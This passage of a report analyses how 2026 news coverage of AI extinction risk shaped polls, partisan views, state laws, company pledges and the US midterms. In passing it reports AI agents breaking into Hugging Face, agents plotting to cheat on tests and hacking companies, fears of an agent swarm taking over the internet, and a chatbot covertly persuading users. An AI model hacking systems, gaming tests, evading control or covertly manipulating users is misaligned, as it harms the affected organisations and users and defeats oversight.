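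Outside a survey, people also have to come across the stories. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The researchers built a chatbot and, after people had used it for a month, had it quietly argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. After eight weeks, this had shifted support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, an effect that could easily be zero. A single, openly persuasive conversation in a survey shifted it by 21 points. The main obstacle was that the chatbot had too few chances to argue. 40 percent of participants never encountered the subject, even though the researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week and changed the platform to steer them towards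 economics.

Existential risk has usually been a small part of AI news, and readers can skip it, although the extinction story was hard to avoid in September 2026. Survey participants can't easily skip what they are paid to read. They also don't see a rebuttal the next day or a more urgent story about something else.

A survey could also make the effect look too small. People talk about a big story with friends, and a worry that everyone seems to share may be harder to dismiss than five headlines on a screen. The result may also depend on when the experiment is run. In early 2024, some of Hoes and Gilardi's participants may hardly have thought about AI extinction, so the headlines would have been new to them. If someone repeated the experiment now, many people in the control group would already have heard the warning, and the headlines might seem to have no effect because earlier coverage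 had already influenced both groups.

Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White ran an experiment on real news by persuading 48 mostly small American outlets to publish stories on agreed subjects in weeks that the researchers chose at random. In 2017 they reported that each round of stories produced extra Twitter posts on the subject over the following week, equal to about 63 percent of a normal day's total. The experiment measured what people talked about, not how much they worried. A similar experiment on extinction stories would have been easier before September 2026, when editors could still have agreed to hold a story back for a week.

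## What polls show before and after the surge in coverage

To tell whether the coverage of September 2026 changed opinion, a pollster would have needed to ask the same question shortly before Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September and again shortly after it. Without the earlier poll, a high figure at the end of the month could mean that opinion had suddenly jumped or that it had been that high for years. Researchers call this kind of comparison a natural experiment, because events rather than a researcher determine when people get the news. It is weaker than the experiments on headlines because the news reached the whole country at once, so there was no control group.

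Few questions about AI meet this standard. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI is rare because most surveys measure opinion at a single point in time. In September, several pollsters wrote new questions about the new story. When news breaks during a survey, political scientists can sometimes compare responses from the day before with those from the day after, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison for Coxon's post.

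### Quinnipiac's polls in March and September

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, came closest to a before-and-after comparison. In it, 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Quinnipiac's March poll, released under the same title, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked about jobs, schools, medical scans, military targets and many other topics, but not about human survival. There is therefore no earlier figure to compare with the 73 percent, and concern may have risen a lot, a little or not at all.

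Quinnipiac did repeat a question about whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives.

| Quinnipiac poll | More harm | More good | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 13% |

The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September one was similar, the margin on the difference between them is about 4.7 points, so the true change was probably between a fall of seven points and a rise of three. Americans did not become noticeably gloomier about AI in their own lives during those six months, even though OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Coxon's warning was reported around the world. They had become much gloomier in the year before that. Gallup (2026) found a similar change, as the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to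 39 percent in 2026, about where it had been in 2023.

The coverage may have had an effect even though the answer didn't change, because someone can come to believe that a future system might kill everyone and still find today's chatbot useful. The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments had roughly this effect. But the unchanged answer does rule out a broad turn against AI in September. It is also weak evidence against the distraction hypothesis, because worry about everyday harm should have dropped if extinction had crowded it out, and a two-point fall is well within the margin of error.

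Quinnipiac's other questions suggest that people took the warnings seriously but did not accept the whole argument behind them. Even after a summer of stories about rogue agents, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous agents doing so. Eighty-six percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. On the pace of development, 30 percent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

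Those last two figures add up to 77 percent. The same share of Americans had already said in the spring of 2025 that companies should create AI slowly and get it right the first time, according to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025). That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Just under two-thirds of the 2,000 adults surveyed favoured a pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe. The wording differs each time, so these polls can't measure a trend, but they do show that large majorities favoured caution before the surge in coverage that people credit with creating those majorities.

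### "Concerned", "likely" and "moderate risk"

Within three weeks of Coxon's post, at least four pollsters had asked Americans about dangers from AI, and each asked about something slightly different. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a poll that Politico commissioned from the London firm Public First. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the network's own poll, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers one for The Economist.

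| Poll | Date | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | Size of the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most people worry |
| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 September | How serious the risks of AI are | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents, 29% of Republicans |
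| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |

Questions about concern tend to get the highest numbers, because even a small chance of a terrible outcome is a good reason to be concerned. Someone who thinks AI has a 1 percent chance of ending humanity could honestly tell Quinnipiac that they were very concerned. The phrase "could potentially" makes it even easier to agree. In March, when Quinnipiac asked only about AI in general, the share who were very concerned was also 38 percent. The match may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if many people answer any question about AI's dangers by reporting how they feel about AI.

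The figure is much lower when a poll asks whether extinction is likely. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll for the magazine The Argument in which 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. The poll ran in late May and early June, so part of the gap between 27 and 73 percent could be a real change in opinion over the summer. But the questions are so different that a gap this large would not be surprising even if nobody had changed their mind.

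People answering surveys seem to use "somewhat likely" for anything they can't rule out, especially when the pollster has just suggested it. In 2023 YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction, and 44 percent said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. In the same poll, 70 percent said so of nuclear weapons and 25 percent of an alien invasion.

Headlines interpreted the answers on Politico's scale differently. The Express Tribune's "see risk" was accurate, but Common Dreams described the same answers as fear in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), and Landymore (2026) described them as terror in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. The largest group in that majority had called the risk moderate, and without them it shrinks from 63 to 37 percent. Landymore also reported that 22 percent saw a very small risk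 or none, more than the 17 percent who chose "almost certain".

Polls differ on whether younger or older people worry more about AI, so a news story could support either claim by citing only one poll. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. But the *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) by AIPI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, found in June that 41 percent of voters aged 18 to 34 were concerned, compared with 73 percent of those 65 and over.

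### Whether AI is moving too fast

Pollsters have asked about the speed of AI development often enough to give a rough baseline for the year. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a Fox News poll from January, and Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives figures for February. YouGov (2026) asked about it in May in another poll for The Economist.

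| Poll in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 59% | 33% | 6% | 2% |
| Pew, 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

The share of people answering "too fast" was 63 percent in Pew's February poll and 64 percent in AP-NORC's September poll, but these figures aren't directly comparable. Pew reported a "not sure" group, while AP-NORC got an answer from nearly everybody. Among people who gave Pew a definite answer, 75 percent said "too fast", so on that basis the share fell by September. The two organisations also used different panels and questions, so this fall doesn't show that the September coverage reassured anyone.

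A second question from YouGov suggests how much such details matter. It was similar to the one in the May poll and was asked three weeks later, but the share of independents who said AI was moving too fast fell from 69 to 59 percent. About a fifth of independents in the later poll chose none of the three speeds, whereas almost everyone in May had chosen one. The form of the question probably caused the drop, so a comparison between pollsters would not reveal an effect of the coverage smaller than ten points. But if September's coverage had made an extra fifth of the country want a slower pace, AP-NORC would very probably have detected it.

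### Liberals, conservatives and the same news

The clearest long-run change is that liberals have become more worried about extinction while conservatives have not. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent.

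If extinction coverage reached both groups and affected them in the same way, both figures should have gone up. So something else was at work, at least on one side. Suppose that everything both groups experienced alike, news coverage included, raised concern by *c* points, and that politics pushed liberals up and conservatives down by an equal *p* points. Then

c + p = 19 and c − p = −1

which gives *c* = 9 and *p* = 10. On these assumptions the coverage could have contributed up to nine points, shared with better chatbots, the break-in and every other development that both groups noticed. If politics instead affected only liberals, *c* would be −1 and the coverage would have done nothing for either group. The two figures alone can't show which version is nearer the truth.

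Party cues are one possible explanation, since people often take their view of an unfamiliar subject from politicians they already trust. President Trump has played down the danger and opposed slowing development. The cues were mixed, though. Lichtenberg notes that the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Coxon's post, but a president's opinion gets repeated much more than a senator's.

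Opposition to the administration fits the timing better than anything else. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a survey of 5,154 adults about confidence in AI to act in the public interest. In late 2024, when a Democrat was president, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans were confident. By August 2026, it was 44 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans, and the overall figure had barely moved. News stories about AI seem unlikely to have raised Republicans' confidence about as much as they lowered Democrats'. A change of president would explain both shifts, particularly since the new president's allies include much of the technology industry.

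Pew's surveys also show that the shift began well before September 2026. According to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), Republicans had been more worried than Democrats since 2021, but the parties were level by June 2025, at 50 and 51 percent. In a March 2026 YouGov poll, 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. The question did not single out AI.

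In the 27-country count by Allaham and colleagues, right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk slightly more often than left-wing ones, at least until October 2024. Conservatives had therefore probably heard the warning, which makes it less convincing that the two sides differ because only one of them encountered it in the news. Conservatives may, however, have heard it alongside the accusation that AI companies were seeking rules that suited them. Another possibility is that the groups' membership has changed, because some worried people who called themselves moderate in 2023 may now call themselves liberal.

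The size of the partisan gap again depends on the question. In the Politico poll, 70 percent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 60 percent of Trump voters, and the two groups were equally likely to call it almost certain. The parties differed by 24 points on the Economist/YouGov question about very serious risks. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Republicans seem quite willing to say that AI might be dangerous but less willing to say that somebody should slow it down, a position roughly in line with President Trump's argument about competition with China.

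### The break-in, jobs and data centres

Polls from the spring and late September come from periods that differ in much more than coverage of extinction. Separating the effect of the July break-in at Hugging Face from that of the September uproar would require a poll from the weeks between. The closest available is the Rutgers survey in August, when overall confidence in AI was 46 percent, hardly different from late 2024. The break-in alone apparently had little effect on general confidence, perhaps because many people had missed it, as Engagious found in its focus groups that month.

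Fear for jobs had been growing for longer. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026. Pew Research Center (2026) recorded a rise from 64 to 71 percent on a similar question. In the AP-NORC poll, roughly eight in ten people said protecting workers mattered, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he later also brought up *Terminator*. When voters have to choose between economic disruption and AI escaping human control as the greater concern, they lean towards economic disruption, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank.

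Data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, may be the most important rival explanation. They use a lot of electricity. Lichtenberg reports that several trackers dated the turn in opinion to February and March 2026, when an even three-way split became majority opposition. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65 percent opposed having an AI data centre in their community and 24 percent supported it. Quinnipiac offered opponents three possible reasons, and 72 percent picked electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise. By September, Gallup and The Economist's poll both found local opposition of 71 percent or more, higher than opposition to nuclear power plants.

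People who blame AI for higher power bills may be more willing to believe the worst about it, so that grievance could make them more concerned about extinction, or at least more likely to tell a pollster they are. The timing also fits the data-centre explanation, because Americans' views of AI in daily life had worsened by March and then held steady. It fits less well for extinction in particular. If resentment of data centres were making people more negative about AI in general, the share expecting more harm in their daily lives should have kept rising through the summer along with the opposition, and it didn't.

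Concern about AI may also drive some of the opposition to data centres. AIPI found that support for banning local data centres fell from 57 to 38 percent when it offered voters safety standards as an alternative. Only 6 percent wanted to allow data centres with no AI rules. AIPI's preferred interpretation is that many opponents really want safer AI and object to data centres because they are a nearby target. That is possible, but support for any option usually drops when a pollster adds another attractive one, and a person who accepts safety standards in a survey might still object to a local data centre because of its noise.

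### Worry, votes and habits

AI is a much less important issue to voters than their fears about it would suggest. In the poll that Jain describes, 27 percent of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

That leaves about 2 percent who both expected extinction and ranked AI near the top, or roughly 7 percent of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, 5 to 6 percent ranked AI near the top. So voters who believed that AI would probably end humanity were only slightly more likely than others to treat it as a priority. Either most of them didn't quite mean what they said, or they meant it but didn't think voting could do anything about it.

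The second possibility has some support. About four in ten people in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on AI, and even among Democrats and Republicans, only about half thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A voter who is worried about AI but trusts none of the people in charge of it has a reason to vote on another issue. However, The Argument's poll was taken in the spring, and the coverage in September might have raised AI's rank among voters' concerns. Agenda-setting research suggests that coverage would affect that rank more than people's estimates of the odds of extinction.

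Worry also doesn't seem to put many people off using AI. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, while the share who had used AI to research something rose from 37 to 51 percent. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), daily personal use rose from 14 to 21 percent between April and November 2025, and the share who never use AI fell from 51 to 38 percent. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. Frequent users may be more concerned because they know more about what the tools can do, or just because they read more about AI.

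One poll result hints at a link between unease about AI and how regularly people use it. In March, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of very liberal Americans had tried AI, compared with 61 percent of very conservative ones, but only 18 percent used it regularly, compared with 28 percent. Liberals are also the group whose fear of extinction has grown. But they have other complaints about AI, such as its energy use and its effect on artists, and YouGov didn't ask regular or lapsed users for their reasons.

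### Britain, and the months after September

Opinion outside the United States is harder to track because far fewer pollsters repeated their questions there. In Britain, YouGov reacted to Coxon's post within two days. Its *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked on 10 September whether the end of all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". This wording sets a higher bar than Quinnipiac's, since a respondent can be concerned about a prospect without calling it realistic. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked its findings to that week's warnings, but worry about the impact of AI covers jobs and schools as well as extinction. Britain is still a useful comparison because a rise there would be harder to attribute to American party loyalty.

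It is unclear whether the concern seen in September lasted. AP-NORC published its results on 8 October, but its interviewers had finished on 28 September, less than three weeks after Coxon's post. No later poll seems to have repeated the Quinnipiac or Politico question, so it is not known whether the 73 percent figure had changed by December.

Polls taken after an earlier burst of extinction warnings, in 2023, give some idea of what to expect. Pew's measure of general unease, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI, rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023. It has hardly moved since, and stood at 52 percent in June 2026. Fear of extinction was less steady. More than 40 percent of both liberals and conservatives told YouGov in 2023 that they were concerned about AI ending humanity, but by the end of 2024 the figure for all adults was 36 percent, according to MarketingProfs'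 *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. It rose again to 43 percent in YouGov's mid-2025 poll, without any event on the scale of Coxon's post. Fear of extinction could dip by a similar amount after September 2026 even if Americans stay as wary of AI in general as they have been for three years.

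## Whether coverage changes policy

Coverage of extinction risk has changed what politicians say about AI, sometimes within a day or two, but there is much less evidence that it has changed the law. American states enacted their main laws on frontier AI before Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, and most of the promises companies made to governments in the next three months were voluntary. The warnings of 2023 had a more visible effect, though the binding part of the American response lasted less than fifteen months.

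### Four routes from the news to the law

A legislator might read a story and change their mind. Evidence of this would be a legislator who had shown little interest before taking a new position or introducing a bill within weeks of the story. Voters might also read the story and press their representatives, which takes longer and should show up in campaign promises and in how highly voters rank AI among other issues.

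Coverage can also make it politically safer for a politician to pursue an existing plan. In that case, the draft bill would predate the story, and the politician's speeches would change while the bill stayed much the same. Finally, coverage might change what AI companies ask for, because a company that expects angry legislators may prefer to help write the rules. Comparing the company's proposals from before and after the story would show whether they changed.

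The dates of bills and news coverage are better evidence of whether coverage changed policy than politicians' explanations are. Legislators would rather say that facts persuaded them than admit to following a headline, and a sponsor who needs votes has an incentive to link an old bill to the week's biggest story.

### Britain and the United States in 2023

In March 2023 the British government published a "pro-innovation" policy that proposed no new AI law. On 24 May Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. Six days later the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction. Sunak responded that the reports would concern people and that the government was looking at the matter "very carefully". On 7 June he announced that Britain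 would host a global summit on AI safety.

Sunak's mention of the reports is unusually direct evidence that coverage prompted a politician to speak. But the executives had already told him about the danger in person, so the coverage probably affected his beliefs less than how quickly and publicly he acted.

The effect of one newspaper article is easier to trace. In April 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth warned in the Financial Times about a race to "God-like AI", and in June the British government put him in charge of its AI taskforce. Ministers had been planning the taskforce since March, largely to develop the country's own AI abilities. Under Hogarth it concentrated on testing models for dangerous abilities, and it became the institute that tested Claude Mythos in 2026.

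At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories included the United States and China, but the declaration imposed no legal duties. A week earlier, Sunak had said that the risk of extinction was nothing to lose sleep over and that Britain would not rush to regulate. He left office in 2024 without introducing a law on frontier AI.

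President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies training models above a certain amount of computing power to tell the government about the training and share the results of their safety tests. The order listed the ability to evade human control through deception as one of the dangers. Officials could have picked up this concern from the companies or from advisers as easily as from the news.

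Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, gave the Associated Press a different account of what had moved Biden, in which AI fakes and a film mattered at least as much as the experts' warnings. Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had learned how software could clone a voice. He had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is a rogue AI, and Reed said the film had given Biden plenty more to worry about.

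Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In February his vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". The summit was part of the series that began at Bletchley, but the French hosts had replaced "safety" in its title with "action". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained in January 2026 that talk of opportunity had replaced the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 just as real danger was getting closer (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

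### Laws and bills from before the resignation

The September coverage cannot explain three state laws on frontier AI. These laws are harder to undo than an executive order, which a new president can cancel in a day, because repealing them takes a vote. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois SB 315 in July 2026. All three require the largest frontier developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Illinois also requires annual independent audits from 2028, which no state had done before, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

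The warnings of 2023 may have helped the state laws pass, but the clearest link between the two is direct lobbying. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind that bill, then wrote SB 53. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so a legislator could vote for it without believing that AI might cause extinction.

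Some of the same legislators were asking for a slower pace before Coxon's post. On 3 September, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on the labs, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, to negotiate a common "pacing framework" that outsiders could verify. The five sponsors cited "recent reports" of agents that had plotted to cheat on tests and hacked real companies. They also wrote of the need to "pace the frontier", which suggests that "Pacing the Frontier", the letter AI company employees had published on 28 July, had reached them, though it drew far less public attention than Coxon did.

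The letter's signatories had asked for an international effort rather than domestic regulation, because a company or country that slowed down alone could fall behind. The Center for AI Safety's 4 August newsletter listed two relevant bills already before Congress. The Frontier Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the government suspend work on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. The letter probably caused neither bill, because a week is very little time to draft one and find a sponsor in the other party.

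Obernolte and Trahan had spent months negotiating over AI safety legislation. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan said the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities moved her to support their proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The same model also influenced the White House, according to a New York Times report cited in Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*. By May the administration was considering an executive order on oversight of frontier models, after more than a year of mostly leaving AI companies alone. People who explained their change of mind in the spring of 2026 talked about cyberattacks and hardly mentioned extinction.

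### The first two days after Coxon's thread

Politicians responded to Coxon's post much faster than to earlier resignations. Lichtenberg called the response "immediate and bipartisan," unlike the response to earlier warnings from the labs. Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had made his "scary as hell" remark and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister wanted an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

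Sanders and Representative Ted Lieu both used the story to promote positions they already held. In April, Sanders had brought American and Chinese researchers together to call for cooperation on AI safety. Lieu called for kill switches in federal law after the resignation, but he had already introduced his bill on the subject.

The clearest sign that Coxon affected legislation is an AI safety bill that three other senators were reportedly working on. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites a Semafor report of 10 September that named them as Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader John Thune. Unnamed people familiar with the talks said that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill and that the senators could introduce it as early as the following week.

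If that is accurate, one post got the Senate majority leader to help negotiate an AI safety bill after years of warnings had failed to. But the speed suggests that the senators already had reasons to want a bill. Cruz had tried in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, and a federal safety law could override state laws. The sources also had an interest in making the bill seem urgent, since they described it as the only realistic chance of passing AI safety legislation before the November elections. Congress passed no such law before the elections, and at the end of November *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) still described American AI legislation as largely stalled.

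OpenAI reacted just as quickly, emailing congressional offices on 9 September to urge them to "act now" on basic safety legislation. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote the same day that the company would support global standards even if they slowed AI development. The uproar probably prompted the email, given the timing. OpenAI had proposed a federal framework three months earlier, but the urgency and the stated willingness to slow down were new.

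Other activity in Congress that week had more to do with the break-in at Hugging Face. Republican senator Josh Hawley sent Sam Altman 16 questions about it for a planned investigation. Sanders invited Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators who had examined the agents' messages, to brief senators in private alongside Geoffrey Hinton.

### Dario Amodei's essays

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes The New York Times, which noted that an employee had quit over safety just days earlier. A reader could easily conclude that the employee, Coxon, had forced Amodei to publish.

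In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two other reasons: that AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the agents in the Hugging Face attack could have caused catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. A chief executive would be reluctant to credit an embarrassing resignation, so Amodei's silence about it is weak evidence that it played no part.

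Amodei's earlier proposals are more informative. In June he had already used *Policy on the AI Exponential* to ask for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and for government power to block or reverse their release, comparing this to how the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. Axios reported the proposal on 10 June in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A week later the Center for AI Safety ran a headline about an Anthropic proposal that the industry slow down collectively.

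Anthropic was already asking for binding rules and some kind of collective slowdown three months before the coverage. In September Amodei made slowing down the main demand and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. He also asked democratic governments to help companies coordinate limits on AI progress, and wanted talks with authoritarian states. Coxon's post could plausibly have affected when Amodei published and how strongly he put the case, but the plan mostly developed ideas that Anthropic and the July letter had already put forward.

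Anthropic's lobbying changed more slowly than its chief executive's essays. In October someone leaked a draft federal bill that the company had given to a few congressional offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, as saying that the draft put Anthropic's June framework into legislative language and that some ideas from the September essay were too new to include. Mowshowitz called it a very bad sign that Anthropic would offer such a text as a starting point, because it suggested that the company would settle for a compromise Mowshowitz finds unacceptable.

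On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, put evaluators inside companies, and limit how fast AI could be used to build better AI. He still thought stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

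Anthropic also adopted its own rule of waiting 14 days between training a model that advances the frontier and using it to improve later ones. It can change this rule at any time. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, noted that Amodei proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the reception outside the company as chilly.

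### Talks with China and the White House accord

The American and Chinese governments had been discussing AI for months before the resignation. After a summit in Beijing in May, President Trump said he and Xi Jinping had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails", and China's foreign ministry soon announced that the two countries had agreed to a dialogue. By early August there were reports of talks planned for September. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The summit schedule can explain the timing of this agreement without any effect from Coxon's post. The channel is also between governments and places no duties on AI companies.

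The September coverage more plausibly influenced the White House accord. Trump met technology executives on 29 September, and *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) described the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Each company promised internal controls, an independent auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports.

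The administration was already working on voluntary safeguards. In May three more companies had agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models, joining OpenAI and Anthropic, and in August the White House had shown several companies an outline of a security framework that it did not publish. But Trump had dismissed calls for regulation, so the coverage probably prompted him to gather the executives for a public signing. He was responding to more than fear of extinction, because the executives also promised to help communities that objected to data centres.

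Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, called its commitments voluntary. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that enforcement was unclear. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the accord's steps into law "over time". Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation for the time being. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps. The same day, Trump said he would never stifle the growth of AI.

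### Money and votes in the midterms

Campaigning over AI began long before the surge in coverage. More than a year before the November 2026 elections, Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported that Wiener and Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, were running for Congress. Leading the Future, a super PAC that Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman backed to oppose restrictive AI laws, started in August 2025. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on an election as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. In 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side.

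Both sides spent money on Bores's Manhattan primary in June. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that groups favouring stronger rules spent $19 million to support him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and told both AI companies in his victory speech that he wouldn't take his cues from them. The attacks may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks started.

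The industry's side had far more money left for the autumn. Leading the Future had $31.5 million at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Public First's super PAC had about half a million dollars, and its two affiliates had under $2 million between them. Much of this spending is better understood as a message to politicians than as an attempt to persuade voters. A legislator who sees $8 million spent on attacking the author of one state law may hesitate before writing a similar one.

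In November the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, and the Center for AI Safety announced that the elections had favoured candidates who backed AI regulation. Extinction coverage was probably not responsible. The president's party nearly always loses House seats in midterm elections, and voters had many other complaints, including data centres. Rogelberg cites research from before the summer in which AI had risen faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. But Representative Bill Foster of Illinois told Politico in September that AI was consistently one of the top issues, and perhaps the top one, for the voters he talked to at home, though he had a reason to emphasise this because he was arguing for a special House committee on AI at the time.

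The elections could still affect the law more than anything else that happened in the autumn. Before they won, House Democrats were preparing the committee, which would have the power to demand documents and testimony. The new majority takes over in January 2027, and Trump can veto whatever it passes.

### Breakthroughs and the race with China

Other kinds of AI coverage have helped the opponents of regulation. A story about a breakthrough suggests that AI is too valuable to slow down, and a story about a race with China suggests that slowing down means losing. Trump used both arguments at the end of September, when he said that AI would be bigger than the industrial revolution and that there was no second place in a race with China. In July, Nvidia's Jensen Huang had promoted a letter in which more than 50 companies described freely downloadable models as essential to American leadership.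 Leading the Future's allies ran an advert against Bores claiming that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules and "crush innovation" (quoted in WYSU, 2026).

In 2025, supporters of fast development tried to turn these arguments into law by having Congress bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei opposed the plan and asked for a national transparency standard instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

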